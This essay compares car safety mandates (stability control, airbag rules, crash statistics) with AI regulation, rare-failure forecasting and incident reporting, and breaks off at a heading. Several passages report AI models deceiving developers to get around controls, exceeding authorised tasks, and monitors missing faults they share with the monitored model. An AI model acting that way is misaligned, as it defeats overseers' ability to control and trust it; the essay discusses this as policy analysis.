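# What the history of industrial safety mandates does and does not transfer to AI developers

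## How a car safety mandate works and what AI developers are asked to do

A safety mandate is a legal requirement that a product or its maker meet a stated safety standard before or during sale. Governments apply such mandates to cars, aircraft, medicines and power stations. The main US mandates for cars are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which every new car sold in the country has had to meet since the 1968 models. American carmakers resisted many of these rules before they took effect, arguing that the required equipment would cost too much and that buyers did not want it. They then installed it, often at a lower cost than they had forecast, and some now advertise it.

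People who want artificial intelligence (AI) companies to take expensive precautions often cite that record. They argue, roughly, that carmakers said safety was too costly and did not sell but adopted it anyway, so frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day) will adopt precautions too, by choice or under law. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a blog post of May 2026, makes this argument plainly. It describes an industry that first denies the harm, then pleads uncertainty, then trusts the market to fix the problem, and, after losing the argument, finds that compliance costs less than it predicted and that safety is a selling point. The post gives no cost figures for the last step. It also claims that car buyers mostly look at price, fuel economy and styling, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with safety being a selling point.

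### Who draws the comparison, and to what end

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) uses the same history to argue for rewarding AI safety now, as groundwork for mandates later. Yonathan Arbel, who teaches law at the University of Alabama, takes Volvo as his model. Volvo shared its three-point seat belt with rivals in 1959 and built a brand on safety, though a Ford safety campaign had failed to give that company an edge three years earlier. Arbel's proposals include a tax credit for safety research, a tax reduction for customers who buy certified systems, preference in federal purchasing and a presidential medal. The research credit follows the one in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies that already had plenty of money a reason to spend more of it on rare diseases. Arbel sees a similar misallocation at AI companies and cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of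 the computing power it had secured and gave the team 1% to 2%.

Arbel gives a political and a technical reason for putting rewards before mandates. The political reason was that Washington showed little interest in binding rules in April 2026, but it has weakened since, because Congress had three serious bills before it by December. The technical reason still holds. "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI," Arbel writes, and a legislature cannot require a device that nobody has designed. Scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a company can present an ordinary improvement as a safety gain. The same problem weakens the tax credit, because an auditor would have to distinguish safety research from other research. Arbel acknowledges this and proposes audits to address it, adding that companies hardly need a modest subsidy to keep improving capability.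 If the rewards do produce good practices, courts could treat those practices as the "reasonable care" that negligence law requires, and regulators could later write them into rules.

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (April 2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts who favour light regulation of new technology, read car history as a warning against early rules. Their example is a pair of bills from 2017, the AV START Act and the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have created a federal framework for judging the safety of driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Both bills failed. More than 278,000 people died in motor vehicle crashes in the United States from 2018 to 2024, and Frazier and Thierer argue that many of them would have lived if driverless cars had arrived earlier, though they do not blame the bills' opponents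 for every death. They grant that seat belts, bumpers and reversing cameras made driving safer. For AI, they want Congress to bar the states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

Congress failed to pass a safety framework, so much of this argument is about who should make the rules, and less of it is about whether there should be any. The argument also relies on a known baseline. Police record human drivers' crashes, so crash data can show whether a substitute is safer. A general-purpose AI model does not replace any single existing harm, and the lives lost by waiting are much harder to estimate.

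Some safety laws older than the car standards failed because they were too vague, and others because they were too specific. Both failures bear on California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), an early attempt to regulate frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The US Steamboat Act of 1838 told inspectors to make sure that hulls were sound and boilers safe, but let each inspector decide what that meant. Boilers kept exploding. Congress specified permitted boiler materials and a pressure test in 1852, but did not set up a central inspection service until 1871. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, by contrast, was too specific. It required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled vehicle and capped speeds at four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. Parliament wrote these limits for steam traction engines of up to fourteen tons, but they also applied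 to one-ton motor cars until 1896.

SB 1047 took two risks by leaving important technical detail to a board that did not yet exist and by setting fixed thresholds for which models it covered. A model had to cost more than $100 million and take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. By early 2025, Anthropic had trained a leading model, Claude 3.7, with just under that number of operations and for a few tens of millions of dollars. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

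### One car standard from crash data to recall

The car standards avoided the vagueness of the 1838 law through a procedure. One example is FMVSS No. 126, which requires electronic stability control on light vehicles. The system compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. When the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels and cuts engine power to bring the car back into line.

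The evidence for the stability control rule came from crash records. Carmakers had sold the system voluntarily since the mid-1990s, at first on expensive models, so by the early 2000s, before the rule, the records covered many cars with it and many without it. Analysts compared crashes of the same models before and after the maker made stability control standard equipment. As a check, they used types of crash that the system could hardly affect, such as being hit while parked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2007), the federal agency that writes the car standards, found stability control highly effective against crashes in which a single vehicle loses control and leaves the road, many of which end in a rollover. It estimated that the system reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34% for passenger cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles.

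Congress ordered action on rollovers in a 2005 transport act, and NHTSA proposed the rule in September 2006. A proposed rule is a public draft that companies, safety groups and private citizens can comment on, and the agency has to answer the substantial points before it issues the final text. Alongside the draft, NHTSA published a preliminary cost-benefit analysis in which it already judged the rule highly cost-effective.

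Such an analysis counts only the benefits that would not have occurred without the rule. For the later rule requiring stability control on heavy trucks and large buses, the Department of Transportation (2015) expected that, without any rule, 34% of new truck tractors and 80% of the affected new buses would have the system by 2018. It therefore counted only the gains from equipping the rest, which it estimated at 40 to 49 deaths and 505 to 649 injuries prevented, at a net cost of $0.1 million to $0.6 million per "equivalent life saved". To calculate equivalent lives, analysts convert each injury into a fraction of a death according to its severity and add these fractions to the deaths. Wide voluntary adoption thus lowers both a mandate's cost and its estimated benefit.

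On 6 April 2007 NHTSA published the final rule for light vehicles, which defines the required equipment and sets a driving test. With the car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, a steering machine turns the wheel one way, then the other, holds it there for half a second and straightens it. One second after the steering ends, the car must be rotating at no more than 35% of its peak rate, and three quarters of a second later at no more than 20%. A car that barely responds to steering could pass that part but be unable to swerve round an obstacle, so the rule also requires an ordinary car to have moved at least 1.83 metres sideways shortly after the manoeuvre starts.

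Carmakers plan models years ahead, so the agency let them phase the system in. It required the system on 55% of vehicles built in the first year, 75% in the second, 95% in the third, and on every light vehicle built from 1 September 2011.

Under US self-certification, a carmaker can sell a car without prior government approval. It declares on a label fixed to each vehicle that the car complies, and the regulator checks afterwards. (In European countries, an authority approves each type of car in advance.) Each year NHTSA buys some new cars from ordinary dealers and has laboratories test them. When a car fails, the agency can investigate and order a recall, which requires the maker to notify owners and repair the fault for free. A false declaration can therefore cost a company far more than it saved by leaving out a part. Makers must also notify owners and make free repairs when a car has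 a safety defect that no standard covers.

### Performance standards, ratings and liability

A performance standard sets the result a product must achieve in a defined test and leaves the design to the maker. The steering test is a performance standard, so it doesn't specify which sensors or software a company should use. A design rule specifies the safety measure itself, as Parliament did when it required the red flag. Engineers usually prefer performance standards because makers can adopt a better or cheaper solution without a change in the law.

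FMVSS No. 126 combines a performance test with an equipment requirement, because regulators specify the means when they cannot measure the result. The steering test detects oversteer, where the rear of the car slides out. NHTSA had no equally good test for understeer, where the car continues straight instead of turning, so it defined the equipment and required that the system be able to limit understeer as well.

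Carmakers also face pressure from safety ratings and liability, which work differently from mandates. A safety rating, such as the stars NHTSA awards after crash tests, informs buyers but sets no minimum, so a company may sell a car with a poor score. Liability allows people who have been harmed to sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives carmakers a reason to take care beforehand. Under US law, a carmaker that meets every federal standard can still be sued for negligence, and a company may add equipment to improve a rating years before any rule requires it. A safety improvement credited to "regulation" may therefore have come from a mandate, a rating, liability, or some combination of them.

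### What a safety feature is for an AI model

AI developers can take several kinds of precaution. The closest to a seat belt is a safeguard, a measure that prevents or limits harmful behaviour or misuse, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon. Developers can also test a model for dangerous abilities before release. They can protect its weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the safeguards. They can delay a release until the protections are ready. Finally, they can train the model to behave as intended (alignment training). The results of this training are part of the model itself, so an inspector cannot point to them as they could to a seat belt.

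All of these require a developer to accept extra expense, extra time or lost capability to make an AI system behave as intended, which is called the alignment tax. Some researchers use the term only for lost capability. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions in 2022, they got worse at some standard language tests, though mixing ordinary training text back in recovered much of the loss. The tax can also be negative. People who compared the answers preferred those of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model more than a hundred times its size that had not had the training.

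The burden of requiring stability control was almost entirely financial, about $111 for a car that already had antilock brakes, by NHTSA's estimate. Carmakers gave up almost no speed or comfort. For a frontier AI developer, the main burden may be weeks of delay or abilities withheld from customers, and a regulator can't calculate either from a parts list.

### The law in December 2026

Most of what governments now ask of frontier developers concerns planning, disclosure and reporting. The main laws and bills are these:

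- California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the protections the company promises to apply, and must report serious incidents to the state.
- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to the California law and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.
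- The European Union's AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model. A voluntary code of practice offers them a way to show compliance. The EU has postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and models would have to meet safety standards that the government sets.
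- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representative Lori Trahan has revised since its introduction in July. It would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

Congress has passed none of the three federal proposals. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, an evaluation regime and a power to block dangerous models. They rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capability. Its weakness, in their view, is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

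None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. The bills also depart from the car model, in which a federal standard displaces any different state standard for the same aspect of a car's performance, so that makers face one rule nationwide. Frazier and Thierer are closer to the car precedent on this point than the bills' sponsors are.

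Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Carmakers partly police themselves, because they certify their own cars, but they do so against a government standard that sets a number to meet. Under SB 53, the developer writes the standard itself, as a safety framework, and the state examines whether the company's account is accurate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends this arrangement as a way of gathering evidence, because companies hold most of the technical knowledge and a legislature that fixes requirements too soon may be stuck with bad ones. It adds that regulation should not end with SB 53, and that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in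 New York and Illinois.

A rule of this kind governs how a company manages risk, so it is neither a performance standard nor a design rule. A regulator can write one even when nobody has agreed on a test. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus around this approach. The MONITOR Act would go further than the car system by requiring a licence before release, which is closer to how governments treat new medicines.

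OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also made voluntary safety promises in an agreement with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has promised to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If AI developers are going to adopt costly safety measures by choice, this agreement is one place where we should see it.

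### How to test the comparison

An outcome, such as carmakers' eventual acceptance of safety mandates, does not transfer from one industry to another, but a mechanism can if the conditions it depended on are also present. Analyzing each part of a safety mandate therefore means identifying the mechanism and the conditions it needed in industry, then checking whether AI developers meet those conditions.

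The stability control mandate began with a comparison of crash records between cars that had the device and cars that lacked it. This comparison required crashes common enough to count, existing records of them, and a device that some makers had sold before it was required. Enforcing the mandate required a test that an outside laboratory could repeat, a product that stayed much the same after the test, and companies that could not reach American buyers without complying. Mandates for AI developers may meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a mandate might bind every serious competitor but have no harm data behind it, or it might rest on an excellent test but take effect after developers have retired the models its drafters had in mind.

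## Crash statistics and AI failures that are rare, delayed or unseen

NHTSA justified the stability control rule with crash records, and years after a rule takes effect it checks such records again to see whether the device worked. Its main source since 1975 has been a census of fatal crashes in the United States, which includes details of each vehicle, the direction of the impact, where people sat and whether they wore a belt. The agency also uses crash records to decide how demanding a standard should be and to correct one that goes wrong. AI developers have no equivalent records, and a useful count of the failures people fear most may come too late.

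### From crash records to lives saved

The agency has to infer how many deaths were prevented, because nobody can observe them. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, explains the method with 1,000 imaginary unbelted drivers who die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 equipment. Energy-absorbing steering columns reduce such deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Three-point belts reduce the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510, and airbags reduce those by 25.3%, to 381, so the three technologies together save 619 of the original 1,000 drivers.

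The agency starts with records of deaths in modern cars and estimates how many more people would have died without safety devices, removing them from the calculation one at a time, newest first. Using this method, Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of the 27,621 lives saved in 2012.

The percentages come from separate comparisons, which can be inaccurate. For seat belts, analysts compared belted and unbelted people in the front seats of the same car. Records up to 1985 showed that belts cut the risk of death by about 48%. In 1986 the same comparison gave more than 60%, although belts had not improved, because states had begun to require them and survivors now had a reason to tell the police that they had been wearing one. NHTSA had to estimate the exaggeration and remove it. Companies that face penalties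 over AI incidents will have similar reasons to distort what they report.

*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) puts a dollar value on these counts for 1968 to 2019. It estimates that the equipment cost $1.05 trillion in 2019 dollars, including the fuel cars burned to carry the extra weight. The equipment prices came partly from studies that took the equipment apart and priced the pieces. The estimated benefits were $17.3 trillion, including the value people place on staying alive and uninjured, or $3.7 trillion counting only economic losses such as medical bills, lost work and damaged property. Benefits exceeded costs on either measure, but nearly four fifths of the larger figure is a valuation of life and health, so the smaller figure is more suitable for readers who distrust such valuations.

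Carmakers would have installed some of this equipment without any rule. The study attributes 56% of the costs and 63% of the net benefits to NHTSA's requirements and treats the rest as voluntary, a split that depends on a judgment about what carmakers would otherwise have done. NHTSA was also assessing its own rules. The study leaves out the cost of campaigns to get people to wear seat belts, though much of the benefit depended on those campaigns, and it does not test any single standard. It is good evidence that car standards as a group were worth having, but it can't show that a new standard would be, in cars or in any other industry.

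### The airbag rule and the children it harmed

The airbag rule caused harm that NHTSA needed crash data to measure and correct. For years FMVSS No. 208, the standard on protecting people in a crash, included a test in which a car hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour with unbelted dummies inside. The agency gave priority to unbelted people because fewer than 20% of Americans wore belts in the early 1980s. An airbag has about 50 milliseconds to fill, and it had to inflate forcefully to stop an unbelted adult. Some bags of that generation deployed at 200 miles an hour or more. A child who had slid forward during braking was hit while the bag was still accelerating, whereas an adult sitting upright reached it after it had filled.

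NHTSA had also expected too much of airbags. In 1977 it predicted that they would cut deaths by 40% and save 9,000 lives a year. It assumed that people would survive real crashes as severe as the 35-mile-an-hour barrier tests that dummies had passed. In 1984 two analysts reviewed about 800 crash deaths and concluded that an airbag would probably not have helped in roughly three quarters of them, for example because the person had been thrown out or had hit the side of the car. The agency halved its forecast, but even the new figure was too high.

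Airbags reduced driver deaths by a measured 12%, a figure based on two methods. The first compared cars from the years when only the driver had an airbag with cars that had none, counting crashes that killed the driver, the front passenger or both. In the cars with a driver airbag, 3,654 drivers and 4,420 front passengers died. In the cars without airbags, 22,535 drivers and 24,168 front passengers died. The ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths was therefore 11% lower with the driver airbag (0.827, compared with 0.932). The second method, which compared frontal crashes with other crashes, gave a 13% reduction.

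By late 1995 NHTSA had identified 30 people whom airbags had killed in crashes they should have survived. The agency already knew of the hazard, and the risk to children was one reason it had repeatedly postponed the rule. Crash records later showed that early passenger airbags raised the risk of death for children aged 12 and under in the front seat by 22%. For babies in rear-facing seats, they multiplied the risk in a head-on impact by about five and a half.

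In March 1997 the agency let carmakers replace the barrier test with a gentler simulated crash on a sled. Carmakers removed some of the propellant or vented the gas differently, and by the 1999 model year almost every new vehicle had the weaker airbags. Kahane reports that child deaths from airbags in low-speed crashes fell 83%, from 353 per billion vehicle-years with the old design to 61.6 with the new one. Protection for adults did not measurably change. A further rule, phased in from 2003, required airbags that stay off or inflate softly when a child is in the seat. Investigators have confirmed no child deaths from these airbags in low-speed crashes, though Kahane adds that police may report such cases less reliably now that they are rare. With most people wearing belts, the agency also lowered the top speed of the unbelted test to 25 miles an hour and raised that of the belted test to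 35.

Thirty deaths is a small number in crash statistics. It was enough to get the fault corrected because investigators had examined the individual crashes and knew how the air bags had killed people, and because carmakers could change the design within two years. The fault also killed people one at a time, which gave the regulator time to act. The comparison with AI depends heavily on whether AI failures would also leave regulators time to act.

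### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a product fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failure in n uses is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

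The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after 1,000 uses without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, but we can't conclude that it is zero.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

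Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a fleet of 10,000 could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and added that "widespread deployment will be the true test". Waymo's cars had driven nearly that far, 271 million miles, without a driver by September 2026, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The company calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. More frequent events gave an answer much sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Deaths are still hard to judge, because the human rate would produce only about three in 271 million miles, too few to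 tell whether a lower count was due to safer driving or luck.

The same arithmetic works for a chatbot. Suppose a developer sends its model 1,000 requests for help with a chemical weapon and the model refuses them all. Its failure rate on such requests is then probably below 0.3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models answer billions a day. If only one query in 100,000 were a request of this kind, a billion queries a day would include 10,000 of them, and a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30 harmful answers a day. To show that the model probably gives fewer than one harmful answer a year, the developer would need about 11 million refusals in a row.

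A computer can run 11 million queries far more easily than a fleet can drive 275 million miles. For AI, running enough trials is therefore less difficult than satisfying the assumptions that the trials are independent of each other and resemble real use.

### Why AI trials are rarely independent

Drivers mostly crash independently of one another, but a chatbot's users all send their queries to the same model. If somebody finds wording that defeats a safeguard and posts it online, thousands of people can use it within hours. This lack of independence also affects testing. If the 1,000 test requests are really 20 requests reworded, and the model treats each group of rewordings alike, the developer has effectively run only 20 trials, and the ceiling on the failure rate is about 14%.

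Cars can share a fault too. Takata supplied airbag inflators for tens of millions of vehicles, and the propellant in many of them slowly deteriorated in heat and humidity until some exploded and sprayed metal at the driver. This was a latent failure, a fault that is present in a system before it has any visible effect in use. Early crash records could not have revealed it because the inflators had not yet aged. But the inflators ruptured one by one over years, and regulators could order recalls while most were still intact.

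In AI, a latent failure may appear only when a model becomes more capable. If a model cannot break into a computer network, its behaviour cannot show whether it would do so uninvited if it could. A million harmless trials of one model put an upper bound on its failure rate, but not on its successor's. Even for one product, the evidence goes out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit may mislead within days or weeks, because companies adjust the model and the software around it and users change their behaviour. It calls for auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold.

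Counting is least useful when the first event could be a catastrophe. The four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 have passed without an AI catastrophe. With each year treated as one trial (n = 4 in the equation above), that record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 53%. Hardly anyone believes the risk has been that high, but their reasons have to come from something other than the record. NHTSA counted the first 30 deaths and then changed the rule, but regulators can't learn that way if the first event kills a very large number of people.

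### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses in a test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic and two academic institutions, estimate that chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for every query in a test set. They either repeat each query many times or, with less computation, calculate the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. Even when a test produces no harmful answers, these estimates show which queries came closest to producing one.

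They next estimate how much worse the worst query gets as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small values. For many kinds of data, the score that marks the top 1/n of queries rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n, so the researchers fit a line through the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. From 1,000 queries, they can estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 would be. They can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer among all the queries, which may be large even when each query looks safe. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

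The misuse experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries per prompt asking how to make them, and the experiments checked forecasts from small samples against much larger ones. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

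This improves on the 3/n rule because it uses information that a count of failures discards, but its limits are similar to those already described. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and the misuse experiments covered only attackers who do not change tactics when they fail. The forecast depends on ten data points, and the line may not stay straight when extended from a deployment of 90,000 queries to billions a day. Most importantly, someone has to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, so the method cannot detect a failure that nobody has thought of.

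### How aviation and nuclear power manage without counts

Aircraft designers and reactor operators also deal with accidents too rare to count, and there is a good case that AI developers can follow their methods. US and European aviation authorities want any system failure that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that by flying alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead break the accident into steps, measure how often each part fails and calculate how often the whole accident would happen.

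Nuclear engineers call this probabilistic risk analysis. Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and that the main emergency pump and its backup each fail to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, all three fail together once in 10 million years. If both pumps also depend on one power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the accident becomes about ten times as likely. Good analysts therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes.

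An AI developer could draw up a similar chain, in which the model attempts something harmful, an automatic monitor misses it and then a human reviewer misses it too. But the monitor is often a model from the same family, trained on much the same data, so it may share the fault it is supposed to catch. Engineers also know fairly well how pumps fail, whereas for AI models they lack both failure rates and a complete list of failure sequences. I expect such an analysis to be useful for finding weak points but unreliable for calculating a final number.

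Both industries also study precursors, the near misses and test failures that show a serious accident is possible. Such an accident can still happen if the people who need to know about a precursor are not told. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. Engineers at the company that had built the reactor warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake could be much worse at full power. The warning never reached the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island. In March 1979 those operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

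In 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks before, and United had told its own pilots but not other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

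In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found those on domestic safety rules quite optimistic. One recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events count as reportable. Another would require a developer to show that it keeps certain risks below a fixed threshold. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and food, while AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves. Even under SB 53, the developer sets its own threshold.

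### What AI incident reports have yielded

Everyday AI harms are already frequent enough to count, as Waymo's crash figures show. Chatbot companies can count some things too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's some 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure measures how many people in distress turn to the chatbot, not whether it helped or harmed them. But the total number of users is known, and a company with such data could compare outcomes before and after a change to the model, much as NHTSA does with cars.

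Public databases are weaker. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have built since 2020, collects mainly press reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. That rise could reflect more dangerous systems, more users or more interest from journalists, and the database has no equivalent of miles driven that would separate these explanations. It is useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but not for calculating how often they occur per use.

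The legal duties have so far produced little that outsiders can use. Under SB 53, large developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the state's first public summary is not due until 2027. New York's law is not yet in force. California's definition of an incident is also narrow, mostly covering events that have already killed or injured somebody. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law leaves out many of the precursors that nuclear and aviation regulators would most want to see.

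One such precursor became public anyway. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is the best evidence in the AI record that a developer can respond to a precursor by giving up a product launch before any known harm to the public.

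But this is one case, and the company designed the test, set the pass mark and decided what to do about the result. Outsiders do not know how often other models have come close to failing, or whether a rival's model with the same fault would have failed the rival's own tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the commercial sacrifice may have been small. For the case to be useful in the way an aviation report is, other developers would need to know what the tests found and how to check their own models for it.

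### Strict rules without a disaster first

Governments have usually imposed safety rules only after people died. In 1937 an American company sold a new antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required drug makers to show that a product was safe before selling it. A 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people and led to the law that created the Federal Aviation Agency. Harm abroad has sometimes led to American laws too. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it, but Congress still tightened the drug law in response in 1962.

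Cars do not quite fit this pattern. The 1966 law behind the federal standards was produced not by a single crash but by a steady toll of deaths and a public campaign that blamed vehicle design as well as drivers. By Kahane's count, 39,130 people died in cars and light trucks that year. People who expect AI rules to develop as car rules did are therefore assuming that AI will cause either a disaster or a visible toll of ordinary harm.

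There are exceptions. Congress required licences for private nuclear reactors in 1954, before any had operated, though people already knew how destructive atomic bombs were. Genetic engineering is a clearer exception, because nobody had been hurt when the rules were introduced. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health banned the riskiest experiments and required special containment for others. But the field was small, its own scientists had asked for restraint, and the government could attach conditions to its funding, which paid for most of the work. It relaxed the rules within a few years as the experiments proved safer than feared.

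AI developers have also asked for restraint, but private investors fund most of their work, so a government would have to pass laws, whereas the National Institutes of Health could withhold a grant. California and the European Union passed laws without a disaster, but those laws require less than the strictest bills before Congress. A disaster would not guarantee that Congress would pass those bills or that other countries would follow. Hatz recounts that after Hiroshima, governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, but the plan failed.

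## Forecasts of what safety will cost

Companies that face a new safety rule usually warn that it will cost too much. Economists call the cost forecast before a rule applies "ex ante" and the cost measured afterwards "ex post". If forecasts are regularly too high, governments have a reason to discount AI developers' estimates of what precautions will cost. Many past forecasts were too high, especially those made by companies. But most of the measurements come from rules on pollution and workplaces, where companies mainly paid for equipment and materials. An AI developer may lose more from delay, or from having to withhold some of its systems' abilities, than from anything it has to buy.

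### How forecasts compare with measured costs

Industry forecasts of what rules will cost have often been too high. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed ten earlier surveys of the subject. In one, Hart Hodges compared forecasts of the cost of 12 environmental and workplace rules, mostly made by the affected industries, with later costs. Every forecast was too high, and 11 of the 12 were more than double the eventual cost. Another covered 17 US rules on vehicle emissions and fuel. Most forecasts of price increases were too high, and industry's were further off than those of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Companies have a motive to overestimate, because a high forecast may persuade a regulator to weaken or postpone a rule.

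Regulators have less reason to exaggerate, so their forecasts are a better test of whether safety tends to cost less than people expect. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared regulators' forecasts with later measurements for 25 rules. Eighteen came from the EPA and the US workplace safety agency, four from California and three from other countries. The paper counted a forecast as accurate if the measured result was within 25% of it or within the regulator's stated margin of error. It assessed cost forecasts separately from forecasts of the reduction in pollution or exposure.

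| What the regulator forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction achieved | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Harrington and his colleagues write in their abstract that regulators overestimated total costs for 12 rules and underestimated them for 6, but the 6 is the figure for unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of a pollutant or repairing one vehicle. Regulators underestimated the total cost of only two rules, both small. For the 18 US federal rules, regulators overestimated the unit cost six times, underestimated it six times and were accurate six times. Nearly all the tendency to overestimate unit costs came from the seven state and foreign rules. Federal regulators' estimates of total costs were too high largely because they misjudged how much of each precaution companies would need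 or carry out.

The sample contains no car safety standards, but the economists mention one in a footnote. NHTSA's rule requiring a third brake light, mounted high at the back of the car, cost about twice as much as the agency had forecast.

### Why forecasts miss

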